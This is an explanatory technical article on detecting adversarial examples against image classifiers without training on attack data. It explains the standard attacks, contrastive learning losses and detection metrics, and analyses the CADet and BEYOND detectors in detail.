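# Detecting adversarial examples with contrastive learning and no attack data

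## Adversarial examples, contrastive learning and what a detector measures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately changed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses a common illustration, in which a classifier correctly labels a picture of a panda but gives a different label to a second picture that looks identical to a human. The name comes from *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which found that an imperceptible change to an image could arbitrarily alter a network's prediction. The altered images often fooled other networks too, including networks that had a different number of layers or were trained on different images.

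One response to adversarial examples is to leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector, a separate test that flags suspicious inputs before anyone acts on the classifier's answer. Many detectors learn from examples of attacks. Others learn only from clean images, often by contrastive learning, which trains a network to produce similar vectors for altered copies of the same image. Such a detector flags an input if its vector's similarity to those of its altered copies, or of other images, differs from what is typical for clean images.

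### What makes a change small

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual definition. Take an image x that a classifier correctly assigns to class c. Another input z is an adversarial example if it is a valid image, the classifier assigns it to a class other than c, and its distance from x is at most ε, the perturbation budget.

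*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) lists three common measures of that distance. L0 counts the pixels that differ, L2 is Euclidean distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single value. A budget of 8/255 normally refers to L∞ and means that the attacker may change every pixel value by up to 8 steps on the 0 to 255 intensity scale. Carlini and Wagner concede that no such distance matches human perception exactly.

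*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) helped explain why such small changes are enough to fool a network. Suppose one unit of a network multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who knows the weights can raise each value with a positive weight by ε and lower each value with a negative weight by ε. With n input values and an average weight size of m, the sum grows by εmn, so the effect increases with the number of pixels even though the change per pixel stays fixed. If ε is 8/255 and the average weight size is 0.01, the sum can shift by about 1 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels (3,072 values) and by about 84 for one of 299 by 299 pixels (268,203 values). Random noise of the same size does far less harm because its effects on the sum mostly cancel out.

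### The attacks in common use

Tests of detectors lean heavily on four attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in the same paper, computes how the classifier's loss changes with each pixel and then moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

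Here J is the loss, θ the network's weights and y the correct label. FGSM takes a single step, so it takes little compute but is rather crude.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and moves the image back within the budget after each one. It often starts from a random point within the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients would do much better than PGD.

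The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. It minimises ‖δ‖ + c·f(x + δ), where δ is the change, f falls to zero or below once the wrong label scores highest, and c sets the weight of f relative to the size of the change. The setting κ (kappa) makes the attack continue until the wrong label leads by a chosen margin.

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack because PGD's fixed step size and usual loss function could make weak defences look strong. It runs four attacks without hand-tuning: two self-adjusting versions of PGD; FAB, which looks for minimally changed examples; and Square Attack, which queries the model but uses no gradients. They tested more than 50 published models with it, and in all but two cases accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported. They offer AutoAttack as a minimum test.

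In their standard form, all of these attacks target only the classifier. An adaptive attack also targets the detector, which makes it a harder test.

### Resisting an attack and detecting one

The best-established defence changes the classifier itself. In adversarial training, developers attack the network while it learns and train it to give the correct label anyway. Mądry and colleagues write this as one problem inside another:

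$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

In the inner problem, the attacker finds the change δ, within the allowed set S, that raises the loss L the most. The outer problem is to find weights θ that keep the loss low even in that worst case. In an early version by Goodfellow and colleagues, training on FGSM examples cut a digit classifier's error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise instead left the error at 86% or more, so exposure to altered images alone does not explain the gain.

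Progress on photographs has been slower. The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 46% of attacked images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. *Be Your Own Neighborhood* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2022) tested four classifiers published in 2020 and 2021. They classified between 62% and 66% of images correctly under AutoAttack, so they still got more than a third wrong. According to the paper, adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images and requires extra computation.

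A detector computes a suspicion score for each input and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. It does not change the classifier's weights or its labels for unflagged images. Flagging an altered image of a panda does not recover the label "panda", so someone has to decide what happens to flagged inputs. The detector may also flag a clean image that the classifier would have labelled correctly.

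The obvious way to build a detector is to train a second classifier to separate clean images from adversarial examples. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) describes two detectors of this kind. Lee and colleagues measured how far an image's features lay from the typical features of each class, layer by layer, and fed the distances to a logistic regression trained on both clean and attacked images. Carrara and colleagues passed a sequence of such distances to a recurrent network. Attackers can choose their attack after the detector has been trained and deployed, and detectors of this kind tend to do worse on attacks that were missing from their training data, so researchers are interested in whether clean data could be enough. *CADet* (Guille-Escuret, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) reviewed earlier work and found that most adversarial detectors relied on known attacks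 for training, naming a single exception.

Mizrahi and colleagues call detectors that use no attack examples "unsupervised", which is slightly misleading because such a detector may still use class labels. "Attack-free" is plainer, but it describes only the training. A developer can train a detector on clean images and then use adversarial examples to choose its threshold.

### Contrastive learning step by step

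Many later methods build on SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) proposed in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*.

1. Draw a batch of images, without labels, and make two augmentations of each one. An augmentation is a harmless alteration; SimCLR combines a random crop, a random colour distortion and a random blur.
2. Treat the two augmented views of one image as a positive pair. The views of all the other images in the batch serve as negatives.
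3. Pass every view through an encoder, a network that turns an image into a vector, and then through a small extra network called a projection head. The resulting vector is the view's embedding.
4. Compare the embeddings, and adjust both networks so that positive pairs become more similar and negatives less so.

Guille-Escuret and colleagues used batches of 1,024 images, which give each view one partner and 2,046 negatives. Training uses no labels, so for a photograph of a panda, photographs of other pandas count as negatives just as photographs of buses do. The encoder therefore learns to match cropped and recoloured versions of the same picture rather than to name what the picture shows.

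The comparison in the last step usually rests on cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Let s⁺ be the similarity between a view (the anchor) and its positive partner, and let s₁, …, s_K be its similarities to K negatives. The InfoNCE loss for that anchor is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(s^+/\tau)}{\exp(s^+/\tau) + \sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(s_j/\tau)}$$

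where τ (tau) is a constant called the temperature. SimCLR's own version goes by the name NT-Xent. The fraction works like a probability of picking the true partner out of a line-up, and the loss is small when that probability is close to 1.

For example, at a temperature of 0.1, two negatives with similarities 0.1 and 0.2 contribute e¹ ≈ 2.7 and e² ≈ 7.4 to the denominator, about 10.1 together. If the positive similarity is 0.9, the positive term is e⁹ ≈ 8,103, the fraction is 8,103/8,113 or 99.9%, and the loss is about 0.001, which leaves almost nothing to correct. If the positive similarity is 0.3, the positive term is e³ ≈ 20.1, the fraction falls to about 67%, and the loss is about 0.41, even though the positive is still the closest of the three.

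The temperature controls how sharply the loss separates these cases. At 0.5, the setting in *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025), the same similarities give losses of 0.37 and 0.91. A low temperature also concentrates training on the hardest negatives. The negative with similarity 0.2 gets 2.7 times the weight of the one with similarity 0.1 at a temperature of 0.1, but only 1.2 times the weight at 0.5.

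### SimCLR, SimSiam and margin losses

Papers on detection use the word "contrastive" loosely, and some of the methods they call contrastive have no negative pairs or do not compare images with each other.

Guille-Escuret and colleagues train their encoder with the second version of SimCLR, which is contrastive in the strict sense. SimSiam, which He and colleagues use instead, comes from *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020). It also makes two views of each image and raises their similarity, but it has no negatives. Without them, training can reach a useless solution called collapse, in which the encoder gives every image the same vector and all similarities equal 1. To prevent this, SimSiam trains a small predictor network to predict the second view's vector from the first view's, as *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) explains. Training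 treats the second vector as a fixed target and sends no correction back through it (the "stop-gradient"), and then the two views swap roles. Chen and He showed by experiment that the stop-gradient is essential to preventing collapse, but they offered only a hypothesis for why.

Margin losses start from class labels. Mizrahi and colleagues present InfoNCE as background and then train with ArcFace, a loss that came out of face recognition. ArcFace gives each class a learned vector, its centre, and measures the angle θ between an image's embedding and each centre. For the correct class it adds a fixed margin m to the angle before computing the loss:

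$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(s\cos(\theta_y + m))}{\exp(s\cos(\theta_y + m)) + \sum_{j \neq y}\exp(s\cos\theta_j)}$$

Here y is the correct class and s is a scale factor that plays the same role as 1/τ. With a margin of 30 degrees, an image 40 degrees from its class centre is treated as if it were 70 degrees away, and its cosine drops from 0.77 to 0.34. Training therefore has to pull the image much closer to the centre than correct classification alone would require. The formula has the same form as InfoNCE but uses class centres in place of the other images, so two photographs of pandas are now pulled toward the same centre.

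The training loss affects what a detector can measure. SimCLR and SimSiam train an encoder to place copies of one image close together, while ArcFace trains it to place each image near the centre of its class.

### What an attack is supposed to disturb

All these detectors are based on the hypothesis that clean training makes certain relations between embeddings stable, and that an attack disturbs these relations even when the picture looks unchanged. Guille-Escuret and colleagues hypothesize that the perturbation makes the encoder worse at matching different alterations of the same image. They argue that an attacker can easily move the embedding of one image but has trouble also moving those of all its altered copies. Mizrahi and colleagues expect an attacked image to drift away from the class centres at several layers of the classifier.

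Guille-Escuret and colleagues found direct evidence for the first version. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they measured an average similarity of 0.972 between altered copies of a clean image and 0.954 between altered copies of an image attacked with PGD. The gap is only 0.018, but clean images vary so little on this measure (the reported variance implies a standard deviation of about 0.009) that the average attacked image is two standard deviations below the average clean one. That difference is large enough to be useful, although the two groups still overlap.

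The detectors of Guille-Escuret and colleagues and of He and colleagues use an encoder separate from the classifier. A standard attack targets only the classifier, so it is less obvious why it should disturb the encoder. Part of the explanation is that adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, as Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013. The augmentations may explain the rest. He and colleagues assume that augmenting an image weakens a finely tuned perturbation, which would make the encoder's representations of the original and its copies less similar. Neither effect is guaranteed. An attacker who knows the encoder can try to preserve the relations between representations, and a harmless image unlike the training data may disturb them without any attack.

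### Counting hits and false alarms

Papers report detection results in several measures that are easy to confuse. To define them, suppose a detector scores 100 clean images and 100 adversarial examples, with higher scores for more suspicious inputs.

| Suspicion score | Clean images | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 80 | 5 |
| Middle | 15 | 15 |
| High | 5 | 80 |

If the detector flags only high scores, it wrongly flags 5 of the 100 clean images, a false-positive rate (FPR) of 5%. It catches 80 of the 100 adversarial examples, a true-positive rate (TPR) of 80%, also called recall. Papers report this rate as "TPR at 5% FPR". Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are adversarial, here 80 out of 85, or 94.1%. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which gives 86.5%. Lowering the threshold changes all four measures.

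| What the detector flags | FPR | TPR (recall) | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scores only | 5% | 80% | 94.1% | 86.5% |
| Middle and high scores | 20% | 95% | 82.6% | 88.4% |
| Everything | 100% | 100% | 50.0% | 66.7% |

AUROC is the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random adversarial example scores higher than a random clean image, with ties counting half. Of the 10,000 such pairs in the counts, the adversarial example scores higher in 8,800 and ties in 1,025, so the AUROC is 0.93. Random scoring would give 0.5. Because AUROC includes thresholds with far more false alarms than any operator would accept, two detectors with the same AUROC can differ a good deal in TPR at 5% FPR.

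F1 is easier to misread. In the example, F1 is higher at the lower threshold, even though that threshold produces four times as many false alarms. A detector that flags everything also scores 66.7% when clean and adversarial inputs are equal in number. In the results of Mizrahi and colleagues, deep neural rejection, one of the older detectors they compare against, scores between 66% and 67% in many of the tests, which is no better than flagging everything if the test set is balanced. Precision and F1 also fall as adversarial examples become rarer, while FPR and TPR stay the same.

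Some papers also report robust accuracy. For a classifier alone, this is the share of test images for which the attack finds no adversarial example. He and colleagues measure it for the classifier and detector together, so an attack must fool the classifier and evade the detector to succeed.

How a paper sets the threshold matters as much as which measure it reports. He and colleagues set theirs so that the detector flags 5% of clean images, which a developer with no attack data could also do. Mizrahi and colleagues try a range of thresholds and report the highest F1 for each combination of attack, classifier and dataset. Finding the best threshold requires adversarial examples from the attack being tested, so their scores are upper limits on what a user without attack data could expect.

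## CADet: comparing an image with altered copies of itself

CADet, short for Contrastive Anomaly Detection, makes 50 altered copies of an image and measures how similar their embeddings are to one another and to those of ordinary images. It treats unusually low similarity as a sign of attack. Guille-Escuret and colleagues presented the method at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2023. They report that it needs no adversarial examples for training or tuning. They developed it from a statistical test that compares two groups of images.

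### A test for groups of images

Suppose a website operator has one folder of clean images and another of recent uploads. A two-sample test checks whether both folders could plausibly have come from the same source. *A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample Problem* (2008) sets out one way to do this, which is to look for a smooth function that takes large values on one sample and small values on the other. If even the best such function has nearly the same average on both, there is no sign of a difference. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) as the largest difference in averages that any function in a certain class can produce. For the class they use, nobody has to carry out the search, because the answer reduces to three average similarities:

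$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(X,X')] + \mathbb{E}[k(Y,Y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(X,Y)]$$

Here k is the kernel, a function that scores how alike two items are. X and X′ are two items from the first source, Y and Y′ are two from the second, and 𝔼 stands for an average. If the average similarity is 0.34 within the first source, 0.30 within the second and 0.28 between them, the result is 0.34 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.28 = 0.08. If the average between the sources were 0.32, the result would be zero.

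To find out whether 0.08 is large, the operator can pool the two folders, split the pool at random into two new groups and recompute the value. The operator repeats this several hundred times. The p-value is the share of results at least as large as the original, counting the original as one of the results. If 9 of 500 random splits reach 0.08, the p-value is 10/501, or about 2%, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

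Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, used this test on adversarial examples. It needed batches of 10 to 100 inputs and could not identify which inputs an attacker had altered. Grosse and colleagues also acknowledged that optimisation-based attacks could defeat their approach. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, argued that the test's usual Gaussian kernel was too limited to detect adversarial data and replaced it with one that a neural network learns.

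Guille-Escuret and colleagues also use a learned kernel, the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a SimCLR encoder, but they don't tune it for the test after contrastive training. They first tried it without any attack, by comparing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-10.1. Other researchers collected CIFAR-10.1 as a second test set to match CIFAR-10, but classifiers are consistently less accurate on it. The test detected a difference in 99.7% of trials with 500 images from each set and in 70% with 200. An earlier learned kernel reached 74% with 2,000 images. As they point out, this comparison is not quite fair, because their encoder was trained on ImageNet and the earlier methods used no outside data. A better comparison is with a network trained on ImageNet with class labels, which detected the difference in 88% of trials with 500 images and 31% with 200.

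Detecting attacked images requires a test that works on much smaller groups. When a group holds only a few images, random splits of the pool give erratic results. The pool also includes the suspicious images, so they affect the standard used to judge them. Guille-Escuret and colleagues therefore propose a variant called MMD with Clean Calibration (MMD-CC), which uses two separate sets of clean images and so needs twice as many. The test still compares the suspicious group with one clean set, but the random splits use only the two clean sets.

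They tested both versions on groups of ImageNet photographs attacked with PGD. The encoder was either the contrastive one or a supervised network of the same design, trained to predict class labels. They report AUROC as a percentage, so 50 is chance.

| Test | Encoder | 3 images | 5 images | 10 images | 20 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | Contrastive | 35.2 | 53.8 | 86.6 | 98.8 |
| MMD-CC | Contrastive | 70.5 | 84.0 | 96.6 | 99.5 |
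| MMD | Supervised | 20.0 | 22.5 | 33.0 | 57.5 |
| MMD-CC | Supervised | 57.4 | 61.3 | 70.5 | 85.8 |

With three images, the ordinary test does worse than chance, tending to rate attacked groups as less suspicious than clean ones. Clean calibration corrects this, but it makes little difference with 20 images and the contrastive encoder, and it did slightly worse than the ordinary test on the larger CIFAR samples. The encoder matters at every sample size. With 20 images and clean calibration, the supervised encoder reaches 85.8, about the same as the contrastive encoder with five.

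### Scoring a single image

An operator usually has to check uploads one at a time and cannot count on receiving 20 attacked images together. CADet therefore creates a group of images from the single image it is testing.

1. Make 50 copies of the image, each with a random crop and possibly a horizontal flip. The crop scale is fixed at 0.75, whereas in training it could be as low as 0.08, and the copies skip the colour changes, blur and grayscale of training.
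2. Pass each copy through the encoder, a ResNet-50 (a common image network with 50 layers), to get a vector of 2,048 numbers. The projection head from SimCLR training plays no part here.
3. Average the cosine similarity over all pairs of copies. This is the in-similarity, m_in.
4. Average the cosine similarity between these copies and 50 copies of each of 300 clean images. This is the out-similarity, m_out.
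5. Combine the two averages into one score, m_in + γ·m_out, where γ (gamma) is a fixed weight. A low score is suspicious.
6. Compare the score with those of 2,000 other clean images.

Fifty copies make 1,225 pairs, so m_in is an average of 1,225 similarities. (The formula printed in the paper divides by a slightly larger number. That would cap m_in at 0.961, below the reported clean average of 0.972, so the reported figures fit a plain average better.)

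The fourth step averages 750,000 comparisons, but it takes much less computation than making each one separately. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after scaling each to length 1. The average of all 750,000 similarities therefore equals a single dot product between the average scaled vector of the test image's copies and that of the clean images' copies. A developer could store one vector of 2,048 numbers in place of the 300 clean images. This also makes m_out easier to interpret, since it measures how closely the test image's vectors point in the average direction of the clean images' vectors.

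The score resembles MMD, except that it adds the between-group similarity, which MMD subtracts because groups that differ have little in common. Guille-Escuret and colleagues add it because they expect both averages to fall when an input is abnormal. An image unlike the training data should lie further from clean images, and the encoder should also be worse at matching its copies.

Without attack data, there is no direct way to find the best value of γ. Guille-Escuret and colleagues choose the value that makes m_in and γ·m_out vary equally among the 2,000 clean images:

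$$\gamma = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(m_{in})}{\mathrm{Var}(m_{out})}}$$

On ImageNet the variances of m_in and m_out are 0.000083 and 0.0017, which gives a γ of about 0.22. With a γ of 1, m_out would vary more than four times as much as m_in from one clean photograph to another, which would hide small changes in m_in. Equal variance is a neutral choice rather than an optimal one, because it gives both parts the same influence on clean images whether or not an attack changes both equally.

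The average clean image has an m_in of 0.972 and a weighted m_out of 0.071, so its score is 1.043. For the average image attacked with PGD, the two parts are 0.954 and 0.068, and the score is 1.022. The difference is 0.021, and 0.018 of it comes from m_in.

The last step turns the score into a p-value. If 30 of the 2,000 clean images score lower than the test image, the p-value is 31/2,001, or about 1.5%. An operator who flags every image with a p-value below 5% should wrongly flag about 5% of clean images, as long as those images resemble the 2,000 used for calibration.

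That gap in m_in is two standard deviations of the clean images, but attacked images vary more (a standard deviation of about 0.014, against 0.009), so the groups overlap more than they would if both varied as little as the clean images. If both followed bell curves, m_in alone would give an AUROC of about 85. The full score reaches 94.88 against PGD, although m_out adds little to the gap. The result may be higher because the values do not follow bell curves. Similarity cannot exceed 1, and a few clean images with very low values could inflate the variance without changing the ranking of most images. Variations in the two parts of the score may also partly cancel out.

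### Results on ImageNet

Guille-Escuret and colleagues tested CADet on ImageNet validation images attacked with PGD, C&W and FGSM. The attacks targeted a separate ResNet-50 classifier, not CADet's encoder. PGD could change each pixel value by up to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 5/255, and FGSM by up to 0.05, about 13/255. CADet's AUROC was 94.88 against PGD, 95.93 against C&W and 97.56 against FGSM, an average of 96.12.

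The CADet paper compares its method with four older ones, including ODIN, feature squeezing and local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). ODIN was designed to detect out-of-distribution inputs, not attacks. Feature squeezing simplifies an image, for example by smoothing it or reducing its colour depth, and checks how much the classifier's prediction changes. LID uses the distances to an input's nearest neighbours to estimate how many dimensions the data around it seem to have.

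The fourth comes from *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* by Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019). Random noise rarely changes the label a classifier gives to a natural image, but a deliberate attack can change it within a few steps. Their detector tests an input for both properties. It adds noise to the input and measures how much the prediction shifts. Then it attacks the input twice, once aiming for a particular wrong label and once for any other label, and counts the steps each attack takes to change the label. It flags the input if any of the three measurements is too large.

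All four detectors normally rely on adversarial examples for tuning. Guille-Escuret and colleagues also built a version of the fourth whose settings come from the mean and variance of its measurements on clean images. The figures below are AUROC averaged over the three attacks.

| Detector | Tuned on attacks | Supervised encoder | Contrastive encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Yes | 63.56 | 61.71 |
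| Feature squeezing | Yes | 91.43 | 92.90 |
| LID | Yes | 92.59 | 91.67 |
| Yu and colleagues | Yes | 82.18 | 89.39 |
| Yu and colleagues, self-calibrated | No | 65.67 | 73.54 |
| CADet | No | 76.57 | 96.12 |

Without attack data for tuning, the detector of Yu and colleagues loses about 16 points with either encoder. This may be because it has three measurements, each with its own threshold. How much each one normally varies can be estimated from clean images, but which of them an attack will change cannot. CADet also has to balance its two measurements without attack data, and giving them equal variance happens to work well on these three attacks.

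The size of CADet's lead over Yu and colleagues' detector is less certain. Yu and colleagues reported that it caught 97.6% of PGD images at a 5% false-positive rate when the attacker did not know about it. That implies an AUROC of at least 92.7, but Guille-Escuret and colleagues measured 84.31 against PGD with a supervised network, even after tuning the detector on attacks. The two tests used different networks and attack settings, so both figures could be right. CADet's lead over feature squeezing with a contrastive encoder, 96.12 to 92.90, is small enough that similar differences could matter there too. Even so, CADet did as well as the tuned methods without the information about the attacks that they had.

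Comparing the two CADet figures shows the effect of the encoder's training more clearly, since the score and the attacks stay the same. Contrastive training raises the average from 76.57 to 96.12. It also helps the detector of Yu and colleagues, but it makes little difference to feature squeezing and slightly lowers the results for ODIN and LID. CADet benefits because it measures how well the encoder matches altered copies of one image, which is what contrastive training teaches. Guille-Escuret and colleagues also consider the encoder well suited to detecting attacks that aim to change a label, because it never learns class labels.

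*Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023), a later benchmark covering many kinds of abnormal input, included a version of CADet that needs less computation and has no contrastive encoder. This version used m_in alone, with five copies per image, and took features from ordinary pretrained classifiers. On a ResNet-50, its AUROC was 71.11 against AutoAttack and 45.37 against PGD, slightly worse than chance. On a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, the figures were 67.48 and 60.64.

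These tests differed from the original ones in several ways, including a budget of 0.05 instead of 0.02 and attacks that targeted the same network that supplied the features. Such a strong attack may push all five copies towards the same wrong class, which would keep them similar to one another. The low scores therefore do not contradict the original results, and they fit the weak performance of the supervised encoder in the first paper. A developer who applies the CADet score to an existing classifier, without training a contrastive encoder, should not expect an AUROC in the nineties.

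### Why the two similarities respond to different inputs

CADet's other task is to recognise photographs of things outside ImageNet's classes. For this, Guille-Escuret and colleagues used plant photographs from iNaturalist and ImageNet-O, which its creators designed to be hard to tell from ImageNet. Their averages for m_in and m_out show which half of the score helps with each task. The table gives each drop as the difference from the clean average, divided by the standard deviation among clean images.

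| Images | m_in | Drop in m_in | m_out | Drop in m_out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet | 0.972 | – | 0.321 | – |
| PGD | 0.954 | 2.0 | 0.306 | 0.4 |
| C&W | 0.954 | 2.0 | 0.302 | 0.5 |
| FGSM | 0.948 | 2.6 | 0.311 | 0.2 |
| iNaturalist | 0.967 | 0.5 | 0.296 | 0.6 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.969 | 0.3 | 0.275 | 1.1 |

Attacks mainly lower m_in. An attacked photograph's embedding stays about as close to those of other ImageNet photographs as before, but its crops match each other less well. A photograph of an unfamiliar object has a lower m_out because its content is further from anything in ImageNet. Its crops still match almost as well as those of a familiar object, since it has no hidden perturbation.

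The evidence is stronger for attacks than for new classes. All three attacks lower m_in by at least two standard deviations and barely affect m_out. ImageNet-O shows the opposite pattern, but for iNaturalist, m_in and m_out drop by nearly the same amount. Guille-Escuret and colleagues suspect that iNaturalist's plant photographs have backgrounds similar to those in ImageNet. Contrastive training teaches an encoder to use the background as well as the object, so similar backgrounds would hide the difference in subject.

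This division also explains why CSI, an earlier contrastive method that uses SimCLR features to recognise new classes, does not carry over to detecting attacks. CSI does not compare copies of the same image with each other, so it lacks the half of CADet's score that responds to attacks. It also multiplies its score by the length of the embedding, which helps with new classes because their embeddings tend to be short, but adversarial perturbations usually make embeddings longer.

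On new classes, CADet's average AUROC was 82.86, slightly below the 85.14 of ViM, the best specialised method in the comparison. The supervised encoder had about the same average, 83.01, but was much better on iNaturalist (95.28 against 83.42) and much worse on ImageNet-O (70.73 against 82.29). Contrastive training therefore has a large advantage only on attacks. Some users may want to detect new classes too, but for anyone who wants to catch only attacks, flagging a harmless photograph of an unfamiliar plant is a false alarm.

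Using m_in alone would make CADet less sensitive to new classes, but m_in can give odd results on them with another encoder. In the later benchmark, Guille-Escuret and colleagues measured an AUROC of 8.30 for m_in on iNaturalist with the vision transformer, so the copies of an unfamiliar plant photograph were nearly always more alike than those of a clean ImageNet image. With the ordinary ResNet-50, the AUROC was 88.08.

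### Computing cost and the single encoder

CADet has to pass 50 copies of every image through the encoder, in addition to running the classifier. In the benchmark, computing m_in with five copies took about five times as long as running the classifier once, while several rival scores added almost no time. Fifty copies would take roughly ten times as long as five. Guille-Escuret and colleagues found that CADet may not lose much accuracy with fewer copies, so a user could probably save a good part of this time. Calibration took less than ten minutes on one graphics processor, and a developer needs to do it only once for a given kind of clean data.

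Training the encoder takes more computation. It took 800 passes through the training images on eight graphics processors, and because such training is so demanding, Guille-Escuret and colleagues tried only one network design, the ResNet-50. They don't consider its results good enough for real-world use and leave open whether a larger encoder would do better. The later test on a vision transformer doesn't answer that question, because that network was trained as an ordinary classifier.

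## BEYOND: checking labels and embeddings of fifty altered copies

BEYOND, short for "Be Your Own Neighborhood", also makes 50 altered copies of an image, but it runs two tests on them. One checks whether the copies get the same label the target classifier gave the original, and the other checks whether their embeddings stay close to the original's. In 2024, He and colleagues published the method at the International Conference on Machine Learning, two years after the first preprint. BEYOND uses ready-made SimSiam encoders, which avoids the long training CADet's encoder needed. It also compares each copy with the original rather than with other copies or stored clean images.

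### Two counts and their thresholds

The encoder is frozen (its weights stay fixed) and has two small networks attached. The classification head is a single layer that turns the encoder's output into a class label. The representation head has three layers and turns the same output into an embedding. Training the classification head requires class labels, but no part of BEYOND requires attacked images for training.

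1. Run the target classifier on the image and record its label.
2. Make 50 copies with random combinations of crops, horizontal flips, colour changes and conversion to grayscale.
3. Pass the original and the copies through the encoder and both heads.
4. Count the copies whose label from the classification head matches the classifier's label for the original.
5. Count the copies whose embedding is close enough to the original's, judged by cosine similarity.
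6. Reject the image if either count is below its threshold.

He and colleagues fix the random seed, so the same image always gets the same 50 copies and the same verdict. The fifth step needs care in implementation because the published pseudocode adds to the count when the cosine is below the cut-off, which would reject images whose copies match well. This rule makes sense only if "cos" stands for a distance, and the accompanying text calls the measure cosine distance.

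The table shows how this might work for two pictures of a panda, one clean and one attacked. All the counts and thresholds are invented.

| | Clean image | Attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's label for the original | Panda | Bus |
| Copies labelled "panda" | 46 | 38 |
| Copies labelled "bus" | 0 | 7 |
| Copies with another label | 4 | 5 |
| Label count (threshold 20) | 46 | 7 |
| Embedding count (threshold 40) | 48 | 29 |
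| Verdict | Accept | Reject |

Most copies of the attacked panda get the correct label. That exposes the attack, because the classifier's label was "bus".

Each test can catch attacks that the other misses, depending on how the attack affects the encoder. If an attack on the classifier has no effect on the encoder, the embeddings look normal, but the copies keep their correct label and the label count is low. If the attack affects the encoder enough that 45 copies are labeled "bus", the label count is high and only the embedding test can catch it. An attack passes both tests if it gives most copies the wrong label and keeps their embeddings close to the original's.

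Together, the two tests may flag at most 5% of clean images. If each flagged 5% by itself, the total would be between 5% and 10%, depending on how much they overlapped. Many pairs of thresholds give a total of 5%, and clean images are not enough to determine which pair catches the most attacks. CADet has a similar problem with the weight γ.

### Why an attacked image should lie further from its copies

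He and colleagues support the embedding test with a first-order argument, which treats the encoder as roughly linear for small changes. Let f(x) be the embedding of a clean image x, and let ∇f(x) describe how the embedding responds to a small change in each pixel. An attack adds a change δ:

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = \nabla f(x)\,\delta$$

Here ε is the attack's effect on the embedding, not the perturbation budget.

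Now write an augmentation as a matrix W. A flip, for example, just rearranges the pixels. The altered copy of the attacked image is W(x + δ), which equals Wx + Wδ. SimSiam trains the encoder to give an image and its copies similar embeddings, so He and colleagues take f(Wx) to be close to f(x). They also assume that the encoder responds to small changes in nearly the same way at both points. This gives

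$$f(W(x+\delta)) \approx f(x) + m, \qquad m = \nabla f(x)\,W\delta$$

where m is what remains of the attack's effect after the augmentation. Subtracting one embedding from the other cancels f(x) and leaves ε − m. The squared distance between the attacked image and its copy is therefore

$$\|\varepsilon - m\|^2 = \|\varepsilon\|^2 + \|m\|^2 - 2\langle \varepsilon, m\rangle \;\ge\; (\|\varepsilon\| - \|m\|)^2$$

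The inequality holds because the inner product ⟨ε, m⟩ cannot exceed the product of the lengths of ε and m. A clean image has no attack effect, so the distance is close to zero.

Suppose the attack shifts the original's embedding by 1.0. If the augmentation reduces the shift to 0.4 in the copy, the embeddings of the attacked image and its copy are at least 0.6 apart. If the shift only falls to 0.9, the minimum distance is 0.1, and if the augmentation does not weaken the attack, it is zero. The actual distance may still be large, since two shifts of length 1.0 at right angles to each other end about 1.4 apart. But if the augmentation changes neither the length nor the direction of the shift, the attacked image and its copy have the same embedding, and the test cannot detect the attack.

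The argument's two main assumptions are that the attack disturbs the separate encoder more than random noise would and that augmentation removes much of that disturbance. He and colleagues take both from earlier studies rather than deriving them mathematically.

The encoder must also match clean images to their copies well and attacked images to theirs badly. If it gave every input exactly the same embedding as its copies, the distance would be zero for attacked images too, so an encoder that is less sensitive to augmentation is not always better for detection. An encoder trained only on clean images could plausibly meet this condition.

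### Which alterations weaken an attack

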